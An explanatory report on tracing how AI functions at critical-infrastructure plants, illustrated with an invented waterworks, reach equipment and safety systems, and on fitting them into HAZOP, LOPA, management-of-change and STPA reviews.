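# Identifying which AI decisions can affect physical processes and safety systems in critical infrastructure

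## How AI output reaches industrial equipment

Water utilities, power companies, gas networks, railways and chemical plants use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, plan maintenance, sort alarms and tune their processes, and some let it set doses and valve positions without human involvement. Engineers were putting fuzzy logic and neural networks into control systems in the 1980s, according to *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* (2025) by the International Society of Automation, a professional body that writes standards for the field. Language models that answer operators' questions are much more recent.

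Some AI outputs end in a report that nobody acts on, while others change how a pump runs, leave a safety device untested, or cut off a town's water. An operator can't reliably tell which from the product's name and has to trace each output from the model to the machinery, which takes a little knowledge of how plants work.

### Sensors, controllers and setpoints

The example throughout is an invented drinking-water works. It takes water from a river, cleans it, adds chlorine to kill germs, and pumps it to a reservoir on a hill, from which it runs down to a town. Two of its three pumps are in use and the third is on standby.

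The computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment like this are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from office IT. Their basic unit is the control loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). One loop at the works controls the chlorine level. In each cycle, a sensor at the outlet measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, which is normally 1.0 milligram per litre. It then calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, the device that does the physical work. Here the actuator is a dosing pump; elsewhere it might be a valve, a breaker or a motor.

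The output of one control loop can also become the setpoint of another, and a control centre can send new setpoints to sites many miles away. Whoever supplies the setpoint therefore steers the process without operating a valve directly. On site, this is usually the operator, who monitors readings and alarms on a screen, changes setpoints, and can switch a loop from automatic to manual control.

Some plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that is separate from normal control and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. NIST associates these systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a real waterworks may well have none. The invented waterworks has a small one with two functions. It shuts off the chlorine feed if a second analyser reads above 3 milligrams per litre, and it opens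 a pump's breaker if a bearing overheats. It does not respond to low chlorine, so the works relies on an alarm at 0.5 milligrams per litre and an operator to act on it.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a study of AI supervision in chemical processes, notes that plants fall back on alarms, operators and safety systems when their automation can't cope with a severe upset. An AI function can therefore do damage by upsetting the process or by impairing the safeguards that would have caught the upset.

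### Five AI functions at one works

An AI function is one use of AI with one kind of output. The unit is smaller than a product, since one product may contain several functions with very different reach. The invented works has five:

- **A** is an optimiser that writes the chlorine setpoint every five minutes, anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4 milligrams per litre.
- **B** is a forecast of the town's water demand, which sets the pump schedule.
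- **C** predicts pump failures from vibration data and moves maintenance dates.
- **D** is a language-model assistant that summarises alarms for the operator.
- **E** is a security tool that can cut a controller off the network when it detects an attack.

Control engineers use "closed loop" for any loop in which the result feeds back into the next correction, so the chlorine loop was closed before anyone added AI to it. The term is narrower when applied to AI. Closed-loop AI changes the process without a person's approval, while advisory AI gives output that a person must act on before anything happens. A is closed-loop, and C and D are advisory. B only outputs a forecast, but it is also closed-loop because scheduling software uses the forecast to run the pumps, and the night operator can override the schedule but doesn't have to approve it. E needs no approval either, but it acts on the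 network and affects the process only through what the network carries.

An AI function can change from advising staff to controlling equipment while keeping its name. In August 2024, the Korean company SK ecoplant announced such a change at its water treatment plants and incinerators. The software had previously suggested settings to staff, but would now choose and apply them itself (The Asia Business Daily, 2024, *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*). An operator who had classed the software as advisory in July would soon have needed to reclassify it.

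### Where the AI sits, and why that doesn't settle it

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort a plant's systems into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the company's business network at level 5. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). This voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure uses the Purdue model to show where AI is used in industrial plants, and deals mainly with machine learning, language models and AI agents. In April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined the Australian Signals Directorate and others in issuing guidance on AI agents (NSA, 2026). NIST is also revising its guide to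 operational technology and plans to add material on AI, ExecutiveGov reports.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and its partners place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1, local controllers | Controllers that run one process or line | Small pre-trained models inside the controller, for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
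| 2, local supervision | Operator screens and the systems behind them | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data for threats and performance |

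An AI system in the office can affect equipment more than one inside a controller, so the order of the table's rows is not a ranking of danger, and the agencies do not claim that it is. In B, the forecast runs on an office server at level 4 and has no connection to any pump, but the pumps' running hours tonight still depend on it. An anomaly detector in a level 1 controller, right next to the equipment, may only add a line to a log.

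A strict boundary between the office and the plant only partly limits how AI output reaches equipment. CISA and its partners recommend that the plant push data out to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. This helps protect against intruders and blocks an outside model from writing to a controller. But B's forecast can still reach the plant without standing access, because the scheduling software loads it as a file. If that path were closed, someone could still bring the forecast in on paper.

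The levels are also becoming less distinct. The agencies describe language models as typically belonging at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. But the automation company Emerson already sells a language model assistant for power and water plants that works at a lower level, inside the control system itself, according to *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*.

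### Routes, and a map of them

It is better to look for the route, meaning the chain of systems and people through which an AI output can change the physical process, a safety system or continuity of service. NIST also counts people as links when it classifies a plant's monitoring equipment. A temperature sensor in a server room may be connected only to a screen that somebody watches, and not to the air conditioning, but NIST still counts the arrangement as OT because the reading is meant to make somebody act.

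A map records each AI function, the routes its output can take to equipment, the barriers on each route, and the worst physical result. For every output, the operator asks whether it can change the process, weaken a safety system, or interrupt service. These questions need separate answers because a tool that never changes a setpoint may still delay the test of a shutdown valve, and a tool that does neither may still take down the control room's screens.

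CISA and its partners ask operators to inventory their AI components and the other components that rely on them. This inventory provides part of the information needed to trace how AI output reaches equipment. The tracing starts with the dependent components, because an AI component can look trivial until someone lists the scheduling software that depends on it.

AI output reaches industrial equipment by five kinds of route: a direct write to a controller, a schedule or plan, a maintenance decision, information that a person acts on, and a loss of availability. Each of the five functions at the works illustrates a different one.

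#### A direct write to a controller

This is the kind most people think of, and it is in service on a large scale. The Korean national water company, K-water, runs AI in 43 treatment plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a set of the company's own slides, describes models that take in live measurements and whose outputs, updated every one to five minutes, set valve openings, chemical doses and the chlorine injection rate. Before AI was introduced, an operator tested the water in a laboratory, consulted a reference table and adjusted the chemical dose by hand, and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the river. Notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on K-water's plant at Hwaseong describe human involvement in the calculated doses as "minimal". After American visitors saw the same plant in November 2025, the American Water Works Association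 (AWWA, 2025) similarly reported that AI runs the inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use.

At the invented works, A's route to the equipment starts with a river temperature sensor, which sticks at 15 °C while the water cools to 4 °C. A uses the false reading to calculate that the water needs little chlorine, and writes a setpoint of 0.6, the lowest its limits allow. The dosing controller accepts the setpoint because it is within range, and cuts the dose. Chlorine works more slowly in cold water, so more germs survive treatment. The alarm doesn't sound because it is set at 0.5, and the safety system doesn't act because it responds only to too much chlorine.

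Every device on that route except one thermometer worked as designed. The limits on A are still useful because they rule out a setpoint of zero or ten, but they can't rule out a value that is reasonable in August and too low in January. Speed makes this kind of route riskier. The agencies warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can grow before operators notice them.

#### A schedule or plan

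K-water also has a counterpart to B. According to Shin, its energy system forecasts demand, calculates the lowest pressure the reservoirs can manage with, and chooses which combination of pumps to run. The appeal is being able to pump at night, when electricity is cheaper. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*. They note that machine learning can perform well on average but badly in the worst case, which a water system has to survive. Their method computes a set of safe pump actions and restricts the learned scheduler to that set.

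The invented works has no such thing. A little arithmetic shows how an office forecast can empty a reservoir:

1. In the afternoon B predicts that the town will draw 500 cubic metres an hour between six in the morning and noon.
2. The scheduling software wants 1,000 cubic metres left at noon, so it plans for 4,000 in the reservoir at six. It runs the pumps just long enough overnight to get there, then leaves them off through the expensive morning hours.
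3. The day turns out hot. The town draws 750 an hour.
4. At ten the reservoir is down to 1,000 cubic metres and a low-level alarm sounds.
5. If nobody acts, the reservoir is empty at 11.20 and the taps run dry.

The operator has eighty minutes between the alarm and the taps running dry. That is plenty of time if the operator sees the alarm and the two pumps start, because together they deliver 1,000 cubic metres an hour, more than the town is using. The map entry for B therefore lists the alarm, the operator and two working pumps as safeguards, and "town without water" as the worst result. A forecast that was 250 cubic metres an hour too low created this risk without any hacking or obvious human error.

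#### A maintenance decision

Maintenance AI is usually considered low risk, although ISA warns that these models have to predict failures accurately or unexpected outages follow. The consultant Denrich Sananda writes in Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT and why secure integration matters* (2026) that a system recommending maintenance schedules "adds very little operational risk". The December 2025 guidance includes a worked example of an AI that predicts generator failures thirty days ahead, and the only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. The example does call for reliable failure detection and treats generator downtime as the problem to solve, but it doesn't list missed failures as a risk.

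Over a few months, C's output can affect the safety system. In March, C reads the vibration data, rates pump 2 healthy and proposes moving its overhaul to June. The maintenance planner has a full calendar and agrees. The crew tests the pump's bearing-temperature trip, one of the safety system's two functions, during each overhaul, so the test moves to June too. C's output includes no warning of this. In May, while pump 3 is away for repair, a bearing on pump 2 overheats. The trip has been faulty since April and doesn't open the breaker, so the motor is ruined when the damage might have been limited to the bearing. The works is left with one pump delivering 500 cubic metres an hour, and on a hot morning the town needs 750.

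C gave advice about dates, and a person approved it. Unlike A and B on the routes above, C still gets a yes on the map to the question about weakening a safety system. An operator would find this only by asking what else happens on the day of an overhaul.

#### Information that a person acts on

According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), language models in control rooms currently work best as backup assistants rather than running the plant. Their role as assistants is nonetheless widening. In *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, Emerson describes agents that guide operators through start-up, shutdown and alarm management. The form of the advice also varies. A summary includes only what is judged important. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and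 colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in an electricity transmission operator's control room that instead presents the evidence for and against a range of possible actions.

D writes summaries. At 3 a.m. the power dips and sixty alarms arrive within two minutes. D condenses them into a short paragraph that reports a supply disturbance, lists pumps 1 and 2 as stopped, and recommends a restart. Everything in the paragraph is correct, but it omits that the dosing pump also stopped and hasn't come back. The operator restarts the main pumps, which send water with too little chlorine up the hill. For the next half hour, doing nothing would have been safer than following the recommendation.

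The full alarm list was on the neighbouring screen the whole time. It belongs on the map as a safeguard between the AI's output and the equipment, though how far a busy operator can be relied on to check it is a separate question. NIST already lists false information to operators, leading them to take the wrong action, among the incidents an OT system may face. An omission in the AI's output can mislead operators in the same way, without any attacker.

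#### A loss of availability

Security companies sell AI for industrial networks as well as office ones. Darktrace's *OT security capabilities* offers to "detect and contain" threats across both. Detection is passive, but containment means acting on a device or its connections, and in a plant that device may be maintaining a chlorine level. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

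E's route begins when an engineer plugs in a laptop to load a new program onto the dosing controller. E classifies the traffic as a likely attack and blocks the controller's network port. The controller keeps running at the last setpoint it received, but the operator's screen stops updating (loss of view) and commands from the control room no longer arrive (loss of control). Two hours later the chlorine tank runs empty. The controller raises an alarm that can't reach anyone, and it keeps trying to dose from the empty tank until someone walks over and looks at the panel.

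The AI itself can also become unavailable. If the server that runs B goes down, the pumps may repeat last night's schedule or wait for a new one that never comes, depending on a default that someone chose when they installed the software. CISA and its partners want any process that uses AI to be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation, and they warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, a figure it takes from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate advises infrastructure operators to be ready to isolate systems for three months,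 as iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reported in July 2026. A forecast hosted in a vendor's cloud could be unavailable throughout that period.

The routes also interact. On the hot morning, the safeguards against B's low forecast leaving the town without water were an alarm, an operator and two pumps. D summarises that alarm, C decides when the pumps are overhauled, and E can cut off the controller that starts them. Reviewers who assess each of the five functions separately could therefore approve B by relying on safeguards that C, D and E can remove.

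## Adding AI to the hazard reviews that plants already do

Process-safety engineers, who work to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, would say that the works needs no new method to catch this. For decades, chemical plants have gone through their equipment piece by piece, writing down what could go wrong and what would stop it. The works can do the same, listing B's forecast as another cause of an empty reservoir and D's summary as something the low-level alarm depends on, along with its wiring and power supply.

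Plants can add AI to their existing hazard reviews without first establishing that it is trustworthy. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, assumes that operators, controllers, sensors and software can all be wrong eventually. A runaway reaction does the same damage whether an operator or an optimiser set it off, so engineers concentrate on what would stop it. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, would let AI optimise and advise, but would give it no power over shutdown logic or trip settings. CISA and its partners tell operators to add the AI's failure states, and ways to bypass it, to their existing functional safety procedures.

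### HAZOP with two more questions

The standard review is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed it in Britain in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). They reasoned that hazards arise when conditions depart from what the designers intended, so a HAZOP team hunts for departures:

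1. The team picks a node, a part of the plant small enough that everyone can agree what it is meant to do.
2. It applies a guideword such as "more", "less", "none" or "late".
3. The guideword and a quantity together make a deviation, such as "more chlorine".
4. The team lists the causes of that deviation.
5. It works out the consequence if nothing intervenes.
6. It lists the safeguards that should intervene.

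A node is usually a pipe or a vessel, but it can also be a single signal in a control system, according to the trade magazine Refining India (2025). A setpoint written by an AI function can therefore be a node.

AI adds a question at step 4 (which AI output can cause this deviation?) and another at step 6 (which safeguard relies on AI?). Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) include a similar test. A plant can begin with a simplified assessment if its HAZOP shows that the machine learning neither starts a dangerous scenario nor helps one spread.

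The worksheet below applies the guideword "more" to chlorine dosing at the invented works. The works has one safeguard not mentioned so far. A third analyser, on the pipe up to the reservoir, sounds an alarm at 2 milligrams per litre.

| Entry | What the team writes | AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cause 1 | The outlet sensor fouls and reads low, so the controller keeps adding chlorine | None |
| Cause 2 | The setpoint is too high | A writes it |
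| Cause 3 | A main pump stops but the dosing pump doesn't slow down | B, through the pump schedule |
| Consequence | Water with too much chlorine to drink reaches the town | |
| Safeguard 1 | The setpoint must lie between 0.6 and 1.4 | A, if the range is a setting in its own software |
| Safeguard 2 | The alarm at 2 sounds and an operator cuts the dose | D may omit the alarm; E may block the command |
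| Safeguard 3 | The safety system shuts off the chlorine feed at 3 | None |

A demand forecast can lead to a chlorine overdose. When B's schedule drops from two pumps to one, the same dose goes into half as much water, and the concentration doubles until the controller corrects the dose. This link is easy to miss when looking only at the forecast. The team found it by starting from the chlorine and tracing what could affect it.

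For safeguard 1, the team can check whether the dosing controller enforces the range. If it does, A can't exceed the range even when A is faulty, but if the range is only a setting inside A, the same fault may also disable the limit.

C doesn't appear at this node because the works tests the chlorine trip on fixed dates. It should appear at another node, "bearing temperature, more", where the safeguard is the trip that C's schedule left untested, but only if somebody asks when that trip was last tested.

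Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment. The team takes one component, lists the ways it can fail and works out the effects of each failure. For D, the list would include no summary, a late summary, an invented alarm and a missing alarm. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) notes that FMEA aims for comprehensive coverage rather than long causal chains. It would be good at finding that D can miss an alarm, but less good at tracing the effects through the operator and the pumps to the town.

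Engineers also misjudge the effects of faults. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, simulated 13 faults in an e-bike's control system, and five had effects that the engineers hadn't expected. A waterworks is much more complex than an e-bike, so a plant that has a simulator has good reason to use it to check its worksheet entries.

### What AI does to the arithmetic

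A HAZOP lists the safeguards without showing whether they are enough. For that, many plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the yearly frequency of the cause by the probability that each protection layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails, and so on.

Suppose the dosing loop at the works fails dangerously once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The tolerable frequency of an overdose reaching the town is once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year.

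| Case | Cause, per year | Alarm and operator fail | Trip fails | Overdoses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| D filters the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A makes the cause more frequent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without AI, the plant exactly meets its target. With both A and D, it misses the target by a factor of a hundred. On these numbers, D reduces the plant's safety as much as A does, even though D never sends a command.

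The first row uses conventional values. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, reports that analysts almost always assume 0.1 failures a year for a control loop, following IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The consultancy Kenexis gives the standard's limit as 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year. An operator who wants to claim a lower rate has to treat the controller as safety equipment.

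*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives one in ten as the typical failure rate for an operator's response to an alarm and one in a hundred as the best achievable. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* adds the conditions that someone must always be present to hear the alarm, be trained in the response, and have about 20 minutes to act. Its slides allow a failure rate of one in a hundred for a trip at safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of four reliability grades.

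The target is lenient. Beedle typically sees targets between 0.0001 and 0.000001 a year for a single hazardous event. The example scheme on Purdue University's slides sets the limit at 0.0001 for a severe injury and 0.00001 for a death. If an overdose could kill someone, the works would exceed the 0.00001 limit even before it installed any AI.

#### Why the alarm loses its credit

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm display, the operator and the equipment connecting them as one function. Once the night shift works from D's summary instead of the full list, D is part of that function, and the alarm can be no more reliable than the summary.

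Analysts already withhold credit in similar cases. In Beedle's worked example, a vessel can overfill because its level controller fails or because an operator makes a mistake during start-up. The high-level alarm gets no credit when the controller fails, because it takes its reading from the same control loop. It gets the usual credit of 0.1 when the cause is the operator's mistake.

D can use up the credit even if it performs well. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives an example in which ordinary control-system hardware alone contributes 0.045 to the alarm's probability of failure. The total allowance is 0.1, which leaves 0.055 for D and the operator together. If D omits one important alarm in twenty, the operator can fail only one time in 200, which is half the failure rate in HSE's best case.

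Setting the layer's failure probability to 1 is still pessimistic. Adding the failure probabilities of the hardware (0.045), D (0.05) and a typical operator (0.1) gives roughly 0.2, or about 0.0002 overdoses a year. LOPA uses 1 because a layer counts only if it reduces risk at least tenfold. The true figure is probably between 0.0002 and 0.001 overdoses a year, and the works misses its target even at the lower figure.

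#### Why the cause becomes more frequent

The figure of 1 a year for A assumes that the team found the setpoint range inside A's own software. The figure is illustrative, since IEC 61511 has no conventional failure rate for a learned optimiser. But A writes a setpoint every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. It could get all but one of them right and still produce one dangerous setpoint a year, so even a vendor's accuracy figure of 99.9% would not be reassuring.

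The standard also prevents a plant from making up the difference by adding more software. Kenexis explains that ordinary control equipment can be credited with a risk reduction of ten at most, and that one LOPA scenario can count the control system only twice. At the works, the dosing loop already counts as the cause and the alarm as a layer, so a new AI anomaly detector in the same control system would get no credit. A table published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) similarly credits the control system only if it isn't associated with the initiating event.

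#### How far to trust the result

Practitioners disagree about which way LOPA tends to err. *LOPA: Friend or Foe* warns that it can create a false sense of security, while Beedle worries that it can exaggerate risk. If each of a complex's 200 control loops failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, the complex would have about 20 dangerous failures a year, which Beedle thinks would make it very unreliable. Many real failures are also slow drifts that somebody notices in time.

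The ratios in the table are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures. If a layer really did work nine times in ten, losing it makes overdoses ten times as frequent, whatever their true frequency.

The calculation also helps identify inexpensive fixes. HSE cites industry guidance that a safety-related alarm should remain on view for as long as it is active. If the works gives the high-chlorine alarm its own panel, D can summarise everything else without affecting the credit. Moving A's range into the dosing controller addresses the other factor of ten.

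### Whether retraining a model counts as a change

A HAZOP describes the plant as it was when the team met. Plants keep it up to date through management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures. The review is meant to ensure that a change doesn't introduce new hazards or unknowingly worsen existing ones, according to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*.

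In the United States, plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must by law review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures before making them. The workplace safety regulator OSHA sets out this duty in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which is available online in the eCFR. The employer must consider the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Staff whose work it affects need training before start-up.

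Installing A would clearly count as a change in technology. It is less clear whether retraining it would, because the rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. If the specification for A says only that it writes a setpoint between 0.6 and 1.4 every five minutes, every retrained version satisfies it, including one that underdoses in January. By contrast, Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* argues that in laboratories any update to a model's weights produces what is functionally a new model, even if the version number stays the same.

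Lab Manager's view is better for safety, but it creates a lot of work. A plant that retrains monthly would need sixty reviews in five years, and engineers who have to sign sixty near-identical forms will stop reading them. A better specification would reduce the load by listing the doses A should choose for a fixed set of river conditions, including cold water and a stuck thermometer. A retrained model that passed those tests could meaningfully be called a replacement in kind, while one that failed would go to a full review. Neither the reviews nor the tests help when the vendor installs an update unannounced, which is one reason to keep a register of AI functions.

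CISA and its partners suggest also feeding individual recommendations from passive AI systems into the plant's existing management of change process. A reviewer would then see C's proposal to move an overhaul from March to June and could ask what else was due to happen that day. The Liaison Council adds in a footnote that even after a plant has confirmed that a model is reliable, it still has to manage the changes to facilities and procedures that come with the model.

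### Adding an attacker

A traditional HAZOP covers accidents. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a security risk assessment, which Kenexis describes as extending the analysis to deliberate attacks. Engineers call the combined exercise a cyber PHA. PHA is short for "process hazard analysis", the general name for reviews like HAZOP.

Plants often pair it with IEC 62443-3-2, a standard for assessing security risks when designing an industrial system. The plant divides its network into zones, identifies the conduits that carry data between them, and sets a target security level for each according to what an intruder could do there. Ed Marszal of Kenexis co-developed a shorter method, the Security PHA Review. The team rereads the HAZOP worksheet and marks every cause an attacker could trigger over the network and every safeguard an attacker could disable. If an attacker could trigger the cause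 in a row and disable all of its safeguards, the plant needs a safeguard that nobody can reach electronically, such as a mechanical relief valve.

*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* applies HAZOP in this way to the control of a dam's spillway gate, including the operator's screen, the sensors and the gate drive. It argues that nodes correspond naturally to control loops. The method can therefore be used well beyond chemical plants.

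A works that already has a cyber PHA has mapped many of the routes by which its AI could affect equipment, since an attacker and an AI function reach the equipment through many of the same setpoints and screens. An attacker can also act indirectly through the AI. Someone who can't reach the dosing controller might falsify the river temperature so that A gets the dose wrong. Koelemij is particularly worried about small changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. A review that considers only sudden, obvious tampering would miss them.

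### Published attempts with machine learning

Much of the recent work on AI and HAZOP uses AI to conduct the review. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues used a language model to analyse a portable water production system. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) surveys similar tools and concludes that they should support experts rather than replace them. These tools may make reviews cheaper, but they don't show an operator what an AI function can do to a plant.

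Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) address hazards from machine learning in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They argue that engineers can anticipate many problems that later look like surprises, but seldom try to before the harm occurs. They illustrate this with one running example and a modified form of STPA, the analysis of unsafe control actions explained in the next section. It is a position paper and does not measure how many hazards the method finds in a working plant.

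The Liaison Council has the most detailed procedure for process plants. It rates each machine learning function by the worst result of a misjudgement and by how much human involvement there is between the misjudgement and that result. The three grades of involvement are none, a person confirming the output, and a person weighing the output as supplementary information.

If a misjudgement could kill someone, the plant has to do a full assessment of its safety systems in all three cases, even when the model only supplies background information. If the worst result is a serious injury, only the supplementary kind is exempt from the full assessment. The guidelines also prohibit giving machine learning any safety function rated SIL 2 or higher. DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a report on the petroleum sector, similarly counts advisory, planning and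 condition-monitoring systems as safety-related, because wrong information can lead to a wrong decision and then to an accident.

The Japanese procedure has a gap that matters for C. One of its use cases is a model that diagnoses deteriorating equipment. If an independent safety system would catch the equipment failure anyway, the plant needn't consider risk avoidance for the model, because the model's only remaining purpose is efficient maintenance planning. At the works, however, C's maintenance planning postponed the test of the independent safety system. A plant should therefore claim this exemption only after checking that the model doesn't affect when that safety system is tested.

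### Where these reviews fall short

HAZOP teams consider one deviation at a time, but an optimiser may move several quantities at once, each by an acceptable amount. A deviation is also a departure from the intended value, which A itself chooses. When A sets chlorine to 0.6 in cold water and the controller holds it there, a team that defined the node's purpose as "keep chlorine at the setpoint" would find no deviation. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) criticises traditional methods more generally for treating safety as a matter of things failing.

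Process-safety engineers can answer that the team should define the node's purpose better. If the purpose is to kill germs, then "less disinfection" is a deviation, and cold water is an obvious cause. The team can also make A's setpoint a node of its own and apply "late" and "wrong for the conditions" to it. This approach depends on somebody in the room knowing the chemistry and thinking of cold water in January, so it is less reliable than a method that would require the team to consider it.

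Errors that occur together are more of a problem for LOPA. Suppose the same data archive feeds A and D, and freezes once in ten years. An hour later, A is still dosing for the river as it was when the archive froze, and D is still summarising the alarms from that time. If the freeze causes the overdose, D is certain to miss the alarm, and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. A team that reviewed A and D in separate rows, and gave D a failure rate of one in ten, would have calculated 0.0001 a year.

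LOPA's rules forbid multiplying probabilities that depend on each other. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees for such cases, which are diagrams that trace an accident back through every combination of failures. The archive would appear once in the tree, beneath both A and D. Fault trees need specialised tools and people who know how to use them, which a small works may not have. It can at least list the data sources of each AI function and give no credit to any safeguard that shares a data source with the cause.

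Hazard analyses can also become outdated between reviews. OSHA's rule requires a plant to revalidate its analysis at least every five years. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* criticises conventional HAZOP as periodic and document-centred, which limits its ability to follow changing risks. Management of change should cover the time between reviews, as it does for a new pump, but it works for AI only if the plant has decided that retraining, a new data source or a move from advice to control will trigger it. SK ecoplant's switch from suggesting settings to applying them would be easy to catch this way, but a gradual change in how much the night staff rely on D would be hard to catch because nobody would file a change request for it.

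Finally, many operators have no duty to do any of this. OSHA's rule applies only above threshold quantities of listed chemicals and flammable materials, so it doesn't cover a waterworks with a small chlorine store. Because the rule aims to prevent catastrophic releases, it doesn't address an empty reservoir even at a waterworks it covers. The guidance from CISA and its partners covers infrastructure more broadly, but it is voluntary.

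An operator without a HAZOP would have to start from scratch, and Alhadiyah, an engineer at a Kuwaiti petrochemical company, says that a HAZOP of a large plant can take weeks or months. But OSHA's rule also accepts simpler methods, including "what if" questions and checklists, where they suit the process. If those methods can be good enough for some hazardous chemical processes, a small waterworks can reasonably use them to review five AI functions. A bigger problem than the missing HAZOP is that nobody will check whether the waterworks did the review.

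### The five functions after review

| Function | Where the team meets it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, chlorine optimiser | Cause of "more chlorine" and "less disinfection" | Can change the process. The controller must enforce the range, and retraining needs a test in cold-water conditions |
| B, demand forecast | Cause of "reservoir level, less"; occasional cause of "more chlorine" | Can interrupt service. The low-level alarm and the standby pump need protection from C, D and E |
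| C, pump failure prediction | Behind the bearing trip, through its test date | Can weaken a safety system. Trip tests need fixed dates that C can't move |
| D, alarm assistant | Behind every alarm that an operator reads through it | Can remove a protection layer. Alarms that earn credit need their own display |
| E, security tool | Behind every command from the control room; cause of "no chlorine" if the tank empties unseen | Can interrupt service and defeat the operator's response. It should alert staff before it blocks a dosing controller |

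A team that answers the two extra questions honestly should find B, D and E fairly easily. The problems with A and C are easier to miss. The team will find C's effect on the trip test only if it asks what each safeguard needs to keep working, and A's underdosing in cold water only if it has written down what the chlorine is for.

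## Working back from the losses that must not happen

Some engineers would make the team write that down first. They begin with the events that must not happen at the works, such as germs getting into the town's water, and work backwards to the people and machines that could cause them. Two well-developed methods do this, and neither starts from a list of AI products. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as a general method for finding hazards. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to protect infrastructure from sabotage.

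### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that a search for broken parts would miss. The Mars Polar Lander's software was designed to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors, but the software's requirements left this out, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them on board, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

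The anti-theft device closely resembles E, the security tool at the works, which can cut off a dosing controller without any information about the chlorine.

A can underdose cold water without a broken part, too. Suppose the thermometer works, but A's developers trained it on summer data and rewarded it for saving chlorine. In January, A works as built, the controller holds the setpoint at 0.6, and germs survive. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that in AI systems generally, every component in a control loop can work properly and its output can still lead to a loss because of the surrounding conditions.

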